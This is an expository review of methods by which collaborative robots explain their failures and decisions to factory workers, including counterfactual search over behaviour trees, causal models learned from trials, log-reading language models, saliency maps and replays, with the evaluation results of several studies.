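The robot's explanation of a failure identifies the check that failed, but the worker may ask about something that never started, such as the missing photograph. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) notes that Han and colleagues did not design their method to explain events that did not occur. The paper's own method answers questions like "Why A and not B?" by working out what would have had to be different for B to happen.

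While the robot works, the software records every change in the state and the result of every node that runs. It also builds a causal model, a network in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each node i of the tree contributes a variable Eᵢ for whether it ran and a variable rᵢ for what it returned. An action node that can choose between several actions also has a variable dᵢ for its choice. The arrows between these variables follow from the rules of the tree:

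- The first child of any node runs whenever its parent runs.
- In a sequence, a later child runs only if the child before it returned "success".
- In a fallback, a later child runs only if the child before it returned "failure".

The tree does not show how its nodes depend on the world, so a programmer has to list which state variables each condition and action reads and which it can change. A separate state model describes how the variables affect each other. Because a value can change while the tick is passing through the tree, the causal model contains a copy of each variable for each stage. This lets the software trace a later event back to an earlier one.

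When someone asks a question, the software restores the recorded values for that moment and selects the variables upstream of the event in question. It sets one of them to a different value, recalculates everything downstream, and checks whether B now happens. If no single change produces B, it tries pairs, then groups of three, up to a fixed limit. It stops at the smallest size that works and returns every successful change of that size.

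### Why was there no photograph?

The worker asks why the robot did not photograph the part. Suppose that the camera was ready and that "pick part" succeeds whenever it runs. These are the single changes that the search would consider, leaving out results such as "running" that make no difference here:

| Change | Would the robot have photographed the part? |
|---|---|
| The loading signal is on | yes |
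| "Part loaded?" returns success | yes |
| "Pick part" runs | yes |
| "Pick part" returns success | yes |
| "Camera ready?" runs | yes |
| "Camera ready?" returns success | yes |
| The camera is not ready | no |
| "Handle part", "process part" or "part loaded?" does not run | no |

Six changes work, and by the method's definition they are equally small. Each gives a valid answer, including "because the camera check did not succeed", which would send the worker to a camera that has nothing wrong with it. (The check did not succeed because it never ran.)

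The loading signal is the most useful of the six answers because it is the only one that refers to something outside the program, so the worker can go and look at it. It also accounts for the other five, which would all have followed if the signal had been on.

Suppose the camera had also been switched off. Turning the signal on would no longer be enough, because the robot would pick up the part and then stop at the camera check. The only single change that would still work is setting the result of "camera ready?" to success, which overrides the state of the camera. The search would stop there and return only that answer. The worker would switch the camera on, and the next part would also go by uninspected.

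Restricting the search to state variables would prevent this. No single change would then produce a photograph, so the search would try pairs of changes and report that the signal was off and the camera was not ready. Love and colleagues suggest filtering the answers by how plausible a change is and whether a person could act on it, but leave this to future work. The choice of filter matters nearly as much as the search for a cobot that must answer an operator in a few seconds.

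### How well the search finds the cause

To test the method, Love and colleagues ran a tree from a starting state, changed one variable in that state and ran the tree again. If the robot behaved differently, the software generated a "why" question at the first point of difference, and the researchers checked whether the answers included the changed variable. They made 1,800 comparisons with randomly generated trees. The behaviour changed in 687 of them, and the answers included the changed variable every time, in less than half a second.

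They repeated the test with a simulated robot that gives people memory exercises. Its tree has 33 nodes and its state has 26 variables, which is closer to what a real cobot cell might need. The method again found the cause in all 196 cases where the behaviour changed, taking at most 1.3 seconds.

A perfect score on this test means the true cause was somewhere in the list. In the memory task, the list averaged almost ten explanations and had as many as 37, and the method does not rank them. The researchers also gave the software a state model that matched the rules of the simulation. In a factory, an engineer would have to write that model, and if the engineer forgot a link between two variables, the software might not be able to find some causes. Love and colleagues have not yet tested the explanations with users or on a physical robot.

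Love and colleagues also gave two language models the same records and descriptions. The models' answers included the true cause in 6% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt, and the smaller model regularly named variables that did not exist. Both models were small enough to run on a local computer, and the researchers acknowledge that a better-designed language-model system might do better.

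### When every check passes and the action fails

A failed check kept the robot still at 14:32, but a movement can also fail after every check passes. For example, Han and colleagues' Fetch robot sometimes cannot grasp a caddy too close to a wall because its gripper has to point downwards and its arm is too short. The tree can report that the grasp failed, but an observer can already see that.

In *Why did I fail?*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) had a robot learn physical reasons of this kind from simulated trials. For their main task, stacking one 5-centimetre cube on another, they ran 20,000 simulated attempts, randomly varying the upper cube's sideways offsets from the centre of the lower one, the drop height, and the colours of both cubes. From the results, an algorithm learned a causal Bayesian network, which records which variables affect the outcome and how likely success is for each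 combination of their values. The outcome depended on the sideways offsets and the drop height, but not on the colours.

Choosing the values at random matters because if the robot always dropped red cubes from higher up, red cubes would fall more often and colour would look like a cause. Ordinary production logs have this weakness, since the controller sets the values and rarely varies them. A factory therefore could not simply feed its logs into the same algorithm.

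After a failure, the software searches outwards from the values of the failed attempt until it finds a combination with a predicted success rate above a threshold, which was 80% in the examples. The explanation is the difference between the two combinations. In one example, the robot dropped a cube from 5 centimetres up, 1.5 centimetres off-centre, which gave a predicted success rate of 58%. A lower drop would have raised it to 91%, so the explanation was that the robot had stacked the cube too high. Moving the cube closer to the centre would also have worked, but the search reported only the height because it tried that variable first. A maintenance engineer deciding which to adjust would want to know about both.

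Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro then compared the predictions with 180 real attempts on each of two robots, a TIAGo service robot and a UR3 arm with a suction gripper. The agreement between predicted and observed success rates was 71% for the TIAGo and 69% for the UR3. The differences were largest at greater drop heights, where the real cubes fell off more often than the simulated ones. In a second task, the TIAGo dropped a tennis ball into containers, and the agreement was 72%. These percentages measure only how closely the probabilities match. The paper gives six example explanations but does not test how often explanations are correct about the cause.

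The method also needs the cube's actual release position. In the experiments, the researchers knew it because they chose the offsets themselves. On a production line, an unnoticed error in a position sensor could both cause the misplacement and hide it from the explanation software.

A follow-up, *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (2022), covers failures that begin with an earlier action. If the conveyor robot grips a part off-centre, for example, the part may stay in the gripper for the photograph and slip only when the robot places it in the tray. Before the robot acts, the method also uses the learned model to predict a failure and look for a correction.

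### What "would have" means

Love and colleagues, like Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, search for a change that leads to a different outcome, but the two groups' answers make different claims. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question: what tends to go together, what happens if somebody intervenes, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera's (2026) review of explanation methods for robots, *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, places the cube-stacking method and Han and colleagues' behaviour trees at the level of intervention.

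In the cube example, the model predicts that 91% of cubes dropped from the lower height will stay on. It can't be used to determine whether the cube that fell this afternoon would have been one of them, because it has no record of the draught or speck of grease that may have helped push it off. "The cube was too high" is therefore only a likely explanation of that fall, though it is good advice for the next attempt.

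Love and colleagues can make the stronger claim because they assume that every node is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. Rerunning the tree with one value changed then shows what the robot would have done in that same case. The assumption suits a check on a light-barrier signal much better than it suits a gripper, and Love and colleagues say it is probably their method's biggest limitation. For the conveyor robot, it would make sense to use the tree to explain why an action did or did not start, and a model learned from trials to explain why an action went wrong.

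### Choosing which actions to explain

Because a robot that explained everything would soon annoy the people beside it, *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* proposes two algorithms for choosing what to explain. They apply to robots programmed with explicit beliefs about the world, goals (or "desires"), and intentions, which are the plans the robot has committed to. Each plan has a triggering event, a condition under which it applies, and a list of steps, some of which may be smaller plans.

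For each action, the first algorithm keeps a list of the actions a person would expect next. If the robot's next action is not on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list. In the kitchen survey, each additional point of surprise on a five-point scale roughly tripled the odds that a participant wanted an explanation.

The second algorithm selects the content of the explanation. In the paper's example, a user asks a robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher, and the robot heads for the dishwasher with empty hands. The algorithm collects the conditions attached to the larger plans that the action serves, then finds the next step that will change one of them. The resulting explanation is that the dishwasher door is closed and the robot is about to open it.

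The paper tests both algorithms on a simulated household robot, and the first would need changes before it could help at the conveyor. It responds to unexpected actions, but the cobot missed the part because it unexpectedly failed to act. The cobot kept waiting, and "wait" followed by "wait" would have been on the list of familiar actions since the first idle minute of the shift. The list also treats an action as familiar after one explanation, even if the person who heard it has left. The paper suggests keeping a separate list for each user, so the cobot would have to identify who is standing next to it.

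### Asking about a safety stop

A cobot may also stop because a person has come too close or because it cannot see clearly enough. *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets workers ask about such stops. Whenever the safety controller makes a decision, the system records the state, the chosen behaviour and the active safety constraints.

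If a worker asks why the robot stopped, the system looks up the active constraint, for instance that somebody had come within 1.5 metres. If the worker asks why it didn't carry on lifting, the system works out which safety limit continuing would have broken. For a question like "What if I step back?", it changes the worker's position in a copy of the state and checks the constraints again. The safety limits stay fixed, so a worker's questions can't reduce the safety distance.

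In the example, a robot is carrying a steel beam across a construction site when a forklift blocks its view. Its confidence in what it can see falls to 0.52, below the required 0.6, and the robot slows down. In a similar exchange, the worker moves from asking about the stop to negotiating how to restart the job. The worker offers to guide the robot past the forklift, and the robot agrees to follow if the worker stays within a metre of its right side.

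Xu and colleagues built a small rule-based prototype and demonstrated it on a simulated sequence of events. They did not test it with workers, so it is unknown whether people under time pressure would ask such questions or understand the answers correctly. "What if" answers are particularly risky because they are based on the state when the question is asked. A worker who hears that the robot can resume once they step back may step back just as a colleague walks in from the other side. The controller would still stop the robot, but the explanation would be out of date.

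### What happens inside a leaf

The nodes at the ends of a tree's branches, called leaves, can each contain a program of any complexity. Suppose the conveyor robot's tree has a new leaf that uses a neural network to judge each photograph, and the robot puts a good part in the reject tray. The explanation generated from the tree is "I rejected the part because the inspection found a defect." This correctly identifies the branch that ran, but the worker wants to know whether the network reacted to a scratch, a reflection or the blue tray underneath.

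Searching for a smallest change also helps little here. The search can rerun a leaf with different inputs, but the input is an image with perhaps millions of pixels, and a list of altered pixels would mean nothing to the worker. A model learned from trials could show that the tray's colour matters, but only if somebody had included tray colour as a variable and varied it at random. The safety system has the same gap, because its record contains the visibility score of 0.52 but not how the perception software calculated it.

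An error inside a leaf can also go undetected, which leaves the robot with no failure to explain. Han and colleagues report that noise in their robot's depth camera sometimes made it confuse two gearbox parts of similar height and pick up the wrong one. If the detection, grasp and placement all return "success", the robot will tell a worker who asks that nothing went wrong, even though the wrong part is in the caddy.

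## What happens when a language model writes the explanation from the robot's logs?

Behaviour trees and causal models can explain only the conditions and variables that an engineer has built into them. A working robot also leaves a much larger record of status messages, warnings, joint positions, camera images and sometimes sound. According to *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024), researchers once turned such records into sentences using predefined structures such as syntax trees. A large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible continuations, doesn't need these structures. It can process log entries in almost any format and answer questions however the worker phrases them, but it may invent a cause if the log doesn't contain one.

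Many robots keep similar logs because they run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework that lets the programs on a robot exchange messages. *ROS Help Desk* (2025), which presents a chat system for diagnosing robot errors, cites an estimate that 55% of the commercial robots shipped in 2024 contained at least one ROS package. Software that explains one ROS robot can therefore read the logs of many others, but the usefulness of those logs depends on what each robot's programmers chose to record.

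### From a log entry to an answer

Suppose the worker at the conveyor asks at 14:35 why the robot skipped a part. A typical system would go through five steps (the log entries are invented):

1. The light barrier, the camera, the arm and the controller have been recording events with time stamps all day.
2. Software picks out the minutes around 14:32 and discards repetitive entries, such as motor temperatures.
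3. It condenses the rest into short lines of text, such as "14:32:04. Action: wait. Part loaded: off. Camera: ready."
4. It puts these lines into a prompt with the worker's question and an instruction to answer briefly.
5. The language model returns a sentence, such as "I waited because the loading signal was off."

The true cause can get lost during filtering or summarising, and the model can add a false one when it writes the answer.

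*Explaining Autonomy* (Sobrín-Hidalgo, González-Santamarta and colleagues, 2024) describes a fairly direct version of this for ROS 2, the current generation of the framework. The program, *explainable ros*, reads the channel that carries the robot's console messages and adds them to the text the model can draw on. Since logs quickly grow too long for a model to use well, the program uses retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up the entries most relevant to a question and passes those to the model.

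The system was tested on a navigation task from the European Robotics League, a social robotics competition, and technical users judged its explanations in a questionnaire. To measure how often explanations are true, and not just how good they seem, researchers need failures whose causes they already know.

### Turning images and sound into text

Liu, Bahety and Song (2023) collected such failures in *REFLECT*. Their system takes in colour and depth images, sound and the state of the robot's gripper. An object detector finds the objects in each image, and simple geometric rules determine their spatial relations. For example, one object counts as "inside" another if more than half of its measured points lie within the other's outline. Another model matches any sound above a set volume to a label from a list, such as "something drops".

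The system keeps a moment if the relations between objects change, a sound begins or ends, or the robot finishes a subgoal, and describes each one in a fixed text format. It then goes through the robot's plan and asks the language model whether each subgoal succeeded, yes or no. After the first "no", it gives the model the events up to that point and asks for the cause of the failure. If every answer is "yes" but the task still failed, it asks what was wrong with the plan.

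In one example, a robot had to boil water. The check failed at 00:44, when the robot tried to put a pot on the stove with nothing in its gripper. The earlier events included the sound of something dropping at 00:36, so the model's explanation was that the robot had dropped the pot on its way to the stove. A description of the final scene alone would have shown only that the gripper was empty.

REFLECT explained 100 simulated household failures. Human evaluators judged 88.4% of its explanations correct and informative when an action had gone wrong, and 84.2% when the plan was at fault. The simulator gave the system an exact list of the objects present and their states. For a physical test, a person remotely controlled a UR5e, an industrial cobot arm, through 30 failures in a toy kitchen. The scores fell to 68.8% (11 of 16) for action failures and 78.6% (11 of 14) for planning failures. Without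 sound, the system explained only eight of the 16 action failures correctly.

A person imitating a robot policy produced the UR5e's motions, so there was no controller whose decisions the explanations could have described. REFLECT infers what happened in the scene, as a bystander would. This can reveal a dropped part, but not why a controller selected "wait". Liu and colleagues also assume that only the robot's actions change its surroundings, an assumption that a moving belt or a colleague reaching into the tray would violate. They report that the method is less effective for low-level control failures, such as an arm that follows its path inaccurately.

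### Choosing which moments to keep

A robot can't send everything it records to a language model. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) measured what is lost when only part of the recording is selected. Its system, RONAR, narrates what Stretch, a one-armed mobile robot, does during household jobs such as putting a cup in a sink. RONAR takes a frame from each recording every 0.2 seconds and adds up the above-average movement in the camera image and the robot's joints. It keeps a frame when the total passes a threshold or when the robot begins a new stage of its plan.

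At the chosen threshold, RONAR kept about 30 of the 1,018 frames in an average run. For 62% of the failures, at least one of these frames fell within 1.5 seconds of the event. Keeping only the frames where the plan moved to a new stage would have left 12 frames and still caught 57% of the failures. Both filters missed many failures, though the language model could sometimes infer what had happened from the frames before and after.

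A missed part would be hard for this kind of filter to catch. The arm doesn't move and the plan doesn't change stage, so only the part passing through the camera's view might trigger the filter. REFLECT would be more likely to catch it, since it checks for changes in the relations between objects, but only if its camera could see the belt.

RONAR summarises the selected frames in words before writing the narration. A reading of 19.23% arm extension becomes "My arm is mostly retracted and not moving much." Users can choose short alerts, a general account without numbers, or a debugging mode with exact values and part names. These modes would suit both the operator and the maintenance engineer at the conveyor.

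Failure explanations were about 11% more accurate when the same language model was given the summaries instead of the raw data. RONAR did 19% better with all its inputs than with camera images alone, so leaving out the robot's internal readings and plan also made the explanations worse. RONAR also did about 11% better than REFLECT, but REFLECT had to work without sound because Stretch has no microphone.

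Wang and colleagues then asked 24 people, most of them young and with university degrees, to find and explain failures in recordings. They were faster with the narrations than with the plain video. Adding plots of the sensor readings to the video did not make them more accurate, so giving factory operators a screen full of live readings may help little. The study used recordings of one robot in one home. The researchers also say that writing the text in two steps makes the system slow.

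### One explainer for each module

RONAR and REFLECT send information from the whole robot to one language model. A robot's software is usually split into modules for tasks such as planning, navigation and speech, and a method that explains one module well may work poorly for another. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each module its own explainer and adds a selector that chooses which one answers a question.

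The test used a TIAGo service robot in a studio apartment. A language model explains the robot's plans and, with a different prompt, explains its navigation from filtered log messages. If the robot runs out of time while speaking, the system reports the timeout with a fixed template. The explainer for the skill of asking a person for help uses a causal model adapted from the counterfactual search for behaviour trees. The last module recommends pizzas, and its explainer uses LIME, a method that ranks the inputs to a decision by how much they influenced it.

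When a user asks a question, the selector looks at the robot's most recent plan. If a skill failed or the plan was invalid, it picks the explainer for that module. Otherwise, a language model chooses an explainer based on the wording of the question.

The researchers prepared 20 scenarios, including blocked paths, invalid plans and people who refused to help. They ran each scenario with three instructions and asked three questions about each run, which gave 180 explanations per method. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that received all the logs and settings, and with a version that ran all five explainers and merged their answers.

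| | HEXAR: selector picks one explainer | One model reads all the logs | All explainers run, answers merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the root cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Contains a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Fully correct (root cause, nothing false) | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Mean time to answer | 1.73 s | 7.86 s | 10.05 s |

An operator with about ten seconds to act could use an answer that arrives in under two seconds, but one that takes eight or ten would come too late.

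Three of the paper's co-authors judged the explanations. They worked independently, did not know which method had produced which text, and disagreed on about 1% of the judgements. No users took part, so the test measured how accurate the explanations were but not whether they helped anyone.

HEXAR's advantage also depends on the mix of scenarios. Eight of the 20 involved asking a person for help, the skill that has the causal model, and the single language model struggled most with these. It was competitive on the other modules, so much of the 27-point gap probably comes from this one skill. The researchers also created the faults themselves and gave the navigation explainer an extensive list of examples of what could go wrong, so the test provides little evidence about faults that nobody anticipated.

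All the methods used phi4, a model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. This would suit a factory that wants to keep its logs on site. A larger model might make fewer mistakes when reading the whole log, but Love and colleagues leave comparing models to future work.

### Why more context brought more false statements

The merged version ran the same explainers as HEXAR, so it nearly always had the right cause available. Its answers included that cause 92% of the time, but 32% of them contained something false.

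In one scenario, the robot was supposed to bring someone coffee but was plugged into its charger, which disables autonomous navigation. HEXAR gave only this reason. The merged version gave it too, but falsely added that the robot's plan was wrong because it had tried to go straight to the living room without first picking up the coffee in the kitchen.

The false claim came from the planning explainer, which often reported problems that did not exist. The researchers conclude that irrelevant context tends to add incorrect information to explanations. The wording of the question probably contributes, because "Why didn't you bring it?" implies that something went wrong, and a language model given only the plan will attribute the fault to the plan. The model that merges the answers then has to select the relevant information, and an invented planning mistake looks highly relevant to a failed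 delivery.

The main weakness of the single model given all the logs was different. It often missed the root cause. At the conveyor, its prompt might contain the missing loading signal, a routine warning about camera exposure and a note that the arm had recently slowed down. All three could plausibly explain a missed part, and the camera "warning" looks more alarming than a loading signal marked "off".

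HEXAR avoids most of these errors by giving the model less input, but this makes it depend on the selector. The selector chose the right explainer 179 times out of 180. In the one exception, the planner had left out the step of going to the living room, and the user asked, "Why didn't you go to the living room?" The selector chose the navigation explainer, which replied that it did not have enough information.

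The missed part could lead to the same mistake. No action failed at 14:32, so the selector would have to rely on the wording of the question, and "Why didn't you photograph the part?" might lead it to choose the camera's explainer. A reply that there isn't enough information would be better than an invented camera fault. A factory could add a rule that sends every question about something that didn't happen to the controller's explainer first.

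Selecting one explainer also limits the answer to one module, so the answer would be incomplete if the loading signal and the camera were both off. Love and colleagues designed the general framework to use several explainers together, but the version they tested always picks one.

### Fixing the facts before the model writes

Another way to prevent false statements is to work out the content of an explanation first and use the language model only for the wording. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) does this with an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. Logical rules derive facts from the ontology and the robot's records, and the language model rewrites these facts in simpler language.

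Their experiment comes closer to factory work than those with household robots. In a laboratory copy of an industrial task, a human operator and a six-joint robot arm with a camera inspected metal solid-state drive cases in trays of 12. If the robot's confidence in its judgement of a case fell below a threshold, it left the case for the operator to check. The researchers recorded 18 runs with one operator. For each run, they calculated the number of inspections, the total time and the number of times the robot was unsure, which they called the "cost".

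The system also works out which runs are typical. For each measure, it sorts the 18 values and finds the narrowest range that contains at least 68% of them (13 runs). A run counts as typical only if all three of its values lie within these ranges. The system then applies its rules to every pair of runs, making 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 comparisons.

At the highest level of detail, the comparisons written directly from the ontology averaged 1,789 words. The language model cut the average to 132, and a standard readability score rose from 48 to 85. One rewritten comparison was still 941 words long and much harder to read than the original. Each explanation took about 10 to 20 seconds to generate, which would be acceptable for a report at the end of a shift but slow for a conversation at the belt.

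The researchers say that the rewriting preserves the meaning, but their measure can't establish this because it only compares how often each word occurs in the two texts. It would treat "run A was faster than run B" and "run B was faster than run A" as identical. The experiment therefore shows that the explanations became shorter and easier to read, but not how many false statements they contained. It also did not include a user study.

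An explanation can also be factually correct but leave out the cause. The researchers changed the robot's confidence threshold between runs, which affected how often it requested a second inspection. The comparisons covered the number of inspections, time and cost, but not the threshold. A maintenance engineer could learn that one tray took longer because the robot was unsure more often, without learning that somebody had changed a setting.

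In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) took the content from the robot's behaviour instead. They learned a compact description of that behaviour from observed states and actions, then gave it to the language model to reduce invented content. In their user studies, people found the explanations as helpful as those written by a human expert. The description is a surrogate model, though, so it may still misrepresent the controller. In *Explaining Robot Failures in ROS using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Scheltinga and Pek (2024) tried to make the language model more reliable by retraining a small part of it to explain navigation failures.

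### Templates or generated text?

Filling in templates is the safest way to control the wording of an explanation, because an engineer can check every template before the robot starts work. Text generated by a language model can handle questions that nobody expected, but someone would have to check each answer separately. *Templated vs. Generative* (2024), by LeMasurier, Tagliamonte and colleagues, compared the two methods for explaining failures from a behaviour tree.

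A language model's summary of sensor data can leave out details needed to explain a failure. REFLECT describes events in a fixed format, but Liu and colleagues also tested summaries written by a language model. With these summaries, the share of correct explanations for failed actions fell from 88.4% to 55.8% in simulation, and from 68.8% to 37.5% with the physical arm. In one case, a robot could not pick up an egg because the fridge was closed, but the model's summary mentioned only the empty gripper and not the fridge.

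RONAR's results seem to conflict with REFLECT's, but the two used different baselines. RONAR found that explanations improved when a language model summarised the raw data first, while REFLECT compared such summaries with text in a fixed format. Together, the results suggest that a model's summary is better than raw data, and that a well-designed fixed format is better still. The language models that Terra and colleagues tried also lost information.

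HEXAR combines the two approaches in its explainer for asking people for help. A template states the change that the causal model found, and a language model makes the sentence sound more natural. In a cobot cell, the screen could show the operator the template's sentence straight away, because a message like "Part not inspected: loading signal off" doesn't need rewording. The language model could then answer follow-up questions.

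### What a work cell has to record

All these systems depend on what the robot records. Love and colleagues designed HEXAR to use a robot's existing logs without changing the rest of its software, but they note that poor logs will limit its explanations. They recommend continuously logging important events in sensing, movement and decision-making, because general records can help explain faults that nobody foresaw. They cite *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017), which proposes equipping robots with something like an aircraft's flight recorder. Accident investigators would be its main users, but a system could use the same data to answer a worker's question. The EU's Machinery Regulation probably would not require a record of a missed part.

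The conveyor cell's log should record the values behind every decision, including decisions to wait. A console log holds only the messages that programmers chose to print. If the controller prints a line when it starts an inspection but nothing when it waits, the log for 14:32 will be empty, and a language model will have to guess why the controller waited.

The log also needs to include the robot's settings and software version. Several faults in the HEXAR test came from changed settings, such as a shorter time limit for speech. An inspection robot that suddenly rejects more parts may have a new confidence threshold, and sensor data won't show who changed it or when.

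Mismatched clocks can also cause errors in the explanation. RONAR pairs each frame with the reading from each sensor that is closest in time. If the clock in the belt's controller is two seconds ahead of the robot's, the loading signal may appear to change before the event that changed it, and a language model could easily reverse cause and effect.

None of these records would reveal the dust on the light barrier. The cell needs a second source of information about the belt, such as a camera that shows a part in front of the barrier while the barrier's signal is off. A microphone might help detect dropped parts, as it did in the toy kitchen, but REFLECT picks out sounds by volume, and in a noisy factory almost everything would exceed its volume threshold.

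At RONAR's rate of five frames a second, an eight-hour shift produces 144,000 frames, so the amount of data soon becomes a problem. Keeping only the summaries would reduce it, but a filter like RONAR's could discard the moments around many of the failures. Keeping the full record for a few days, and for longer after an incident, would give engineers time to find what the filter missed.

The cell should also store each generated explanation with the log entries, prompt and model version used to produce it. An investigator who has only the sentence from the screen can't tell whether the planning fault it describes was recorded in the log or added by the language model.

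## What can pictures, projections and replays explain?

If the inspection network rejects a good part, neither the log nor a sentence written from it shows what in the photograph caused the rejection. A picture with the right region marked would at least show the worker where to look.

### Covering the image patch by patch

A saliency map is an image overlay that marks the regions to which a robot's output is most sensitive. One simple way to make it works without access to the inside of the network. Software covers a small patch of the camera image, runs the network again and measures how far the action output moves:

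S(p) = ‖π(x) − π(xₚ)‖

Here x is the camera image, xₚ is the same image with patch p covered, and π(x) is the policy's action for x. The double bars stand for the size of the difference, which for a single number is the difference without its sign. For a list of joint speeds, the software squares the differences, adds them and takes the square root. It computes S for every patch and colours the image so that patches with a high S stand out. A 640 by 480 pixel image contains 300 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so one map takes 300 extra runs of the network.

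Suppose the conveyor robot's network outputs the probability that it should inspect, and this is 0.10 when a blue tray arrives (the numbers here are invented). Covering an empty stretch of belt in the image with a grey square changes the output to 0.11, so S is 0.01. Covering the tray instead changes it to 0.55, so S is 0.45. The map is therefore bright over the tray, which gives an engineer good reason to send a grey tray down the belt and see whether the arm moves.

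The result depends on the choice of cover. A grey square makes the blue tray look more like the grey trays in the training images. A square filled with the average colour of its surroundings would still be blue, so the output would hardly change and the tray would seem irrelevant. The method also misses duplicate evidence. If the blue at either end of the tray is enough to stop the arm, covering only one end changes nothing, so both ends get a low score.

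Even a good saliency map shows only where in the image something mattered. A bright patch over the tray could mean that the tray's colour, its edge or a reflection mattered. Because S has no sign, the map doesn't show whether the patch made the robot more or less likely to inspect. Some saliency maps look convincing even when they hardly depend on what the network has learned, so they need separate tests of faithfulness.

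People also draw different conclusions from the same kind of map. In *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026), users looked at heatmaps of a neural network in augmented reality, which overlays computer graphics on a person's view of the real world. One user trusted the network more because the heatmaps showed what it was seeing. Another said the experience "made me trust less because I discovered more problems", and finding those problems would help an engineer. Users most often suggested industry, manufacturing and medicine as applications, and one wanted to check that a network detects a car component from all the important angles. That kind of check would fit better in the weeks before an inspection robot starts work than during a ten-second stoppage.

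### Picking the moments when the choice matters

A saliency map covers one image, and a robot may process thousands in an hour. Somebody has to choose which moments are worth showing. The gap between a learned controller's best and worst Q-values is one way to choose. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average instead:

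C(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s, a)

Here |A| is the number of possible actions. The state is critical if C(s) is above a threshold that the designer sets.

Suppose the robot can pass a part, reject it or wait, and these actions have values of 10, 2 and 3. The average is 5, so C(s) is 10 − 5 = 5. With a threshold of 4, the software would show this state to the worker. If the values were 10, 9 and 8, the average would be 9 and C(s) would be 1, so the software would leave the state out.

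Comparing with the average works well when only one action is good, but it can miss states where only one action is harmful. If nine of ten possible movements are worth 10 and the tenth, which hits a worker's hand, is worth −20, the average is 7 and C(s) is only 3. The same threshold would exclude this state, although the gap between the best and worst actions is 30. That gap would be a better measure for safety-relevant states in a cobot cell.

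Huang and colleagues also define a critical state without using value estimates, as one where the policy strongly favours a few actions over all the others. This definition makes sense only for a policy trained with a reward for acting randomly wherever the choice makes little difference. With a hand-written controller that always takes the same action in a given state, every state would look critical.

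To test the idea, the researchers trained two neural networks to steer a simulated car along a highway. The better one crashed about once every 700 time steps. The worse one crashed about once every 640 and also failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. For each network, software took the most critical tenth of the states from 10,000 recorded time steps, sorted them into ten groups of similar states and picked the most critical state from each group.

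Sixty online participants saw these ten states, a one-minute drive or randomly chosen states. They then said how likely they would be to take control in various situations. People who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take over from the worse network than from the better one, while the other two groups made no such distinction. Trust ratings showed the same pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant. Seeing the critical states also made people less likely to take over from either network, so they relied more on the worse one too.

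In an earlier experiment, 72 participants saw such sets of pictures from the video game Pong. Their trust ratings fell sharply when one picture showed the paddle making a wrong move, but not when the set was missing a critical state, although such an omission suggests that the policy doesn't treat that situation as important. People could therefore trust a cobot too much after seeing ten pictures that include the jam and the open guard door but no hand on the belt.

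### Showing which plan the robot is following

Some jobs can be done well in several ways, but only if both partners choose the same one. A cobot could hold a housing while the worker inserts the screws, or the worker could hold it while the cobot drives them in. If each expects the other to hold the housing, it falls.

*Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Pandya, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) explains such a joint strategy with a short series of pictures. The software groups many recorded or simulated runs of the task by similar strategy. For each group, it looks for landmark states, situations that every run in the group passes through. The first picture shows a branching point, the last situation that the different strategies have in common. In pilot studies, many users said some text would help, so the researchers had ChatGPT briefly describe what happens between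 one landmark and the next.

They tested the pictures in person with two simple computer games. In the maze game, a human and a robot player each had to collect a jewel from behind a door, and a door stayed open only while the other player stood on a button. In the navigation game, three players had to reach their goals without colliding. The researchers recruited 49 people but, because of technical errors, analysed data from only 43. Participants saw captioned landmark images, videos that paused at each captioned landmark, plain videos or no explanation. The groups were small, with seven to 14 people per game.

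In the maze, people who had seen either landmark version finished their first game significantly faster than people without an explanation. Plain videos did not make people significantly faster. People also followed the robot's suggested strategy more often after landmark images than after plain videos. In the navigation game, all three forms of explanation made people faster, perhaps because the players only had to keep out of each other's way.

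In the maze comparison, the landmark versions had captions and the plain videos did not, so the words may have made much of the difference. The result therefore does not show that still pictures are better than videos. The explanations also gave no measurable advantage when participants later played with a new robot partner with an unannounced random strategy. By then everyone had practised the same game several times, which probably helped them as much as any explanation could.

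Participants saw these explanations before they played. A cobot could show the same pictures afterwards, marking the landmarks it had passed. A worker who sees that the robot has picked up the housing and carried it to the screw station can tell which plan the robot was following and when it committed to that plan.

### Replaying a past action

By the time somebody asks about a robot's action, the objects involved may be gone. *Mixed-Reality Robot Behavior Replay* (Han, Williams and Yanco, 2022) describes a replay system for the Fetch robot that fills a caddy with gearbox parts. The robot repeats its earlier movements while a projector marks where the missing objects were. In one replay, the arm reaches for an empty spot on the table while a patch of green light shows the wood chip it had picked up after mistaking it for a gearbox part.

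A programmer chooses which part of the robot's behaviour tree to record and adds code that starts a recording before that part runs and stops it afterwards. A database stores the commands to the arm, gripper, head and wheels, together with any projected graphics and speech. For a replay, software retrieves these messages, lines them up on a common clock and sends them again.

Han and Yanco tested such replays with 665 participants, who had to infer three things about the robot's past behaviour: where it had grasped the wrong object, why it had made a detour and which section of the caddy it had wrongly put a part into. The replays used physical movement, projection and speech, alone or together. All three together gave the best results overall, but the most efficient form depended on the question:

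- For the detour, 60% of participants worked out the reason from the projection alone, which showed the obstacle in yellow and the path as arrows on the floor.
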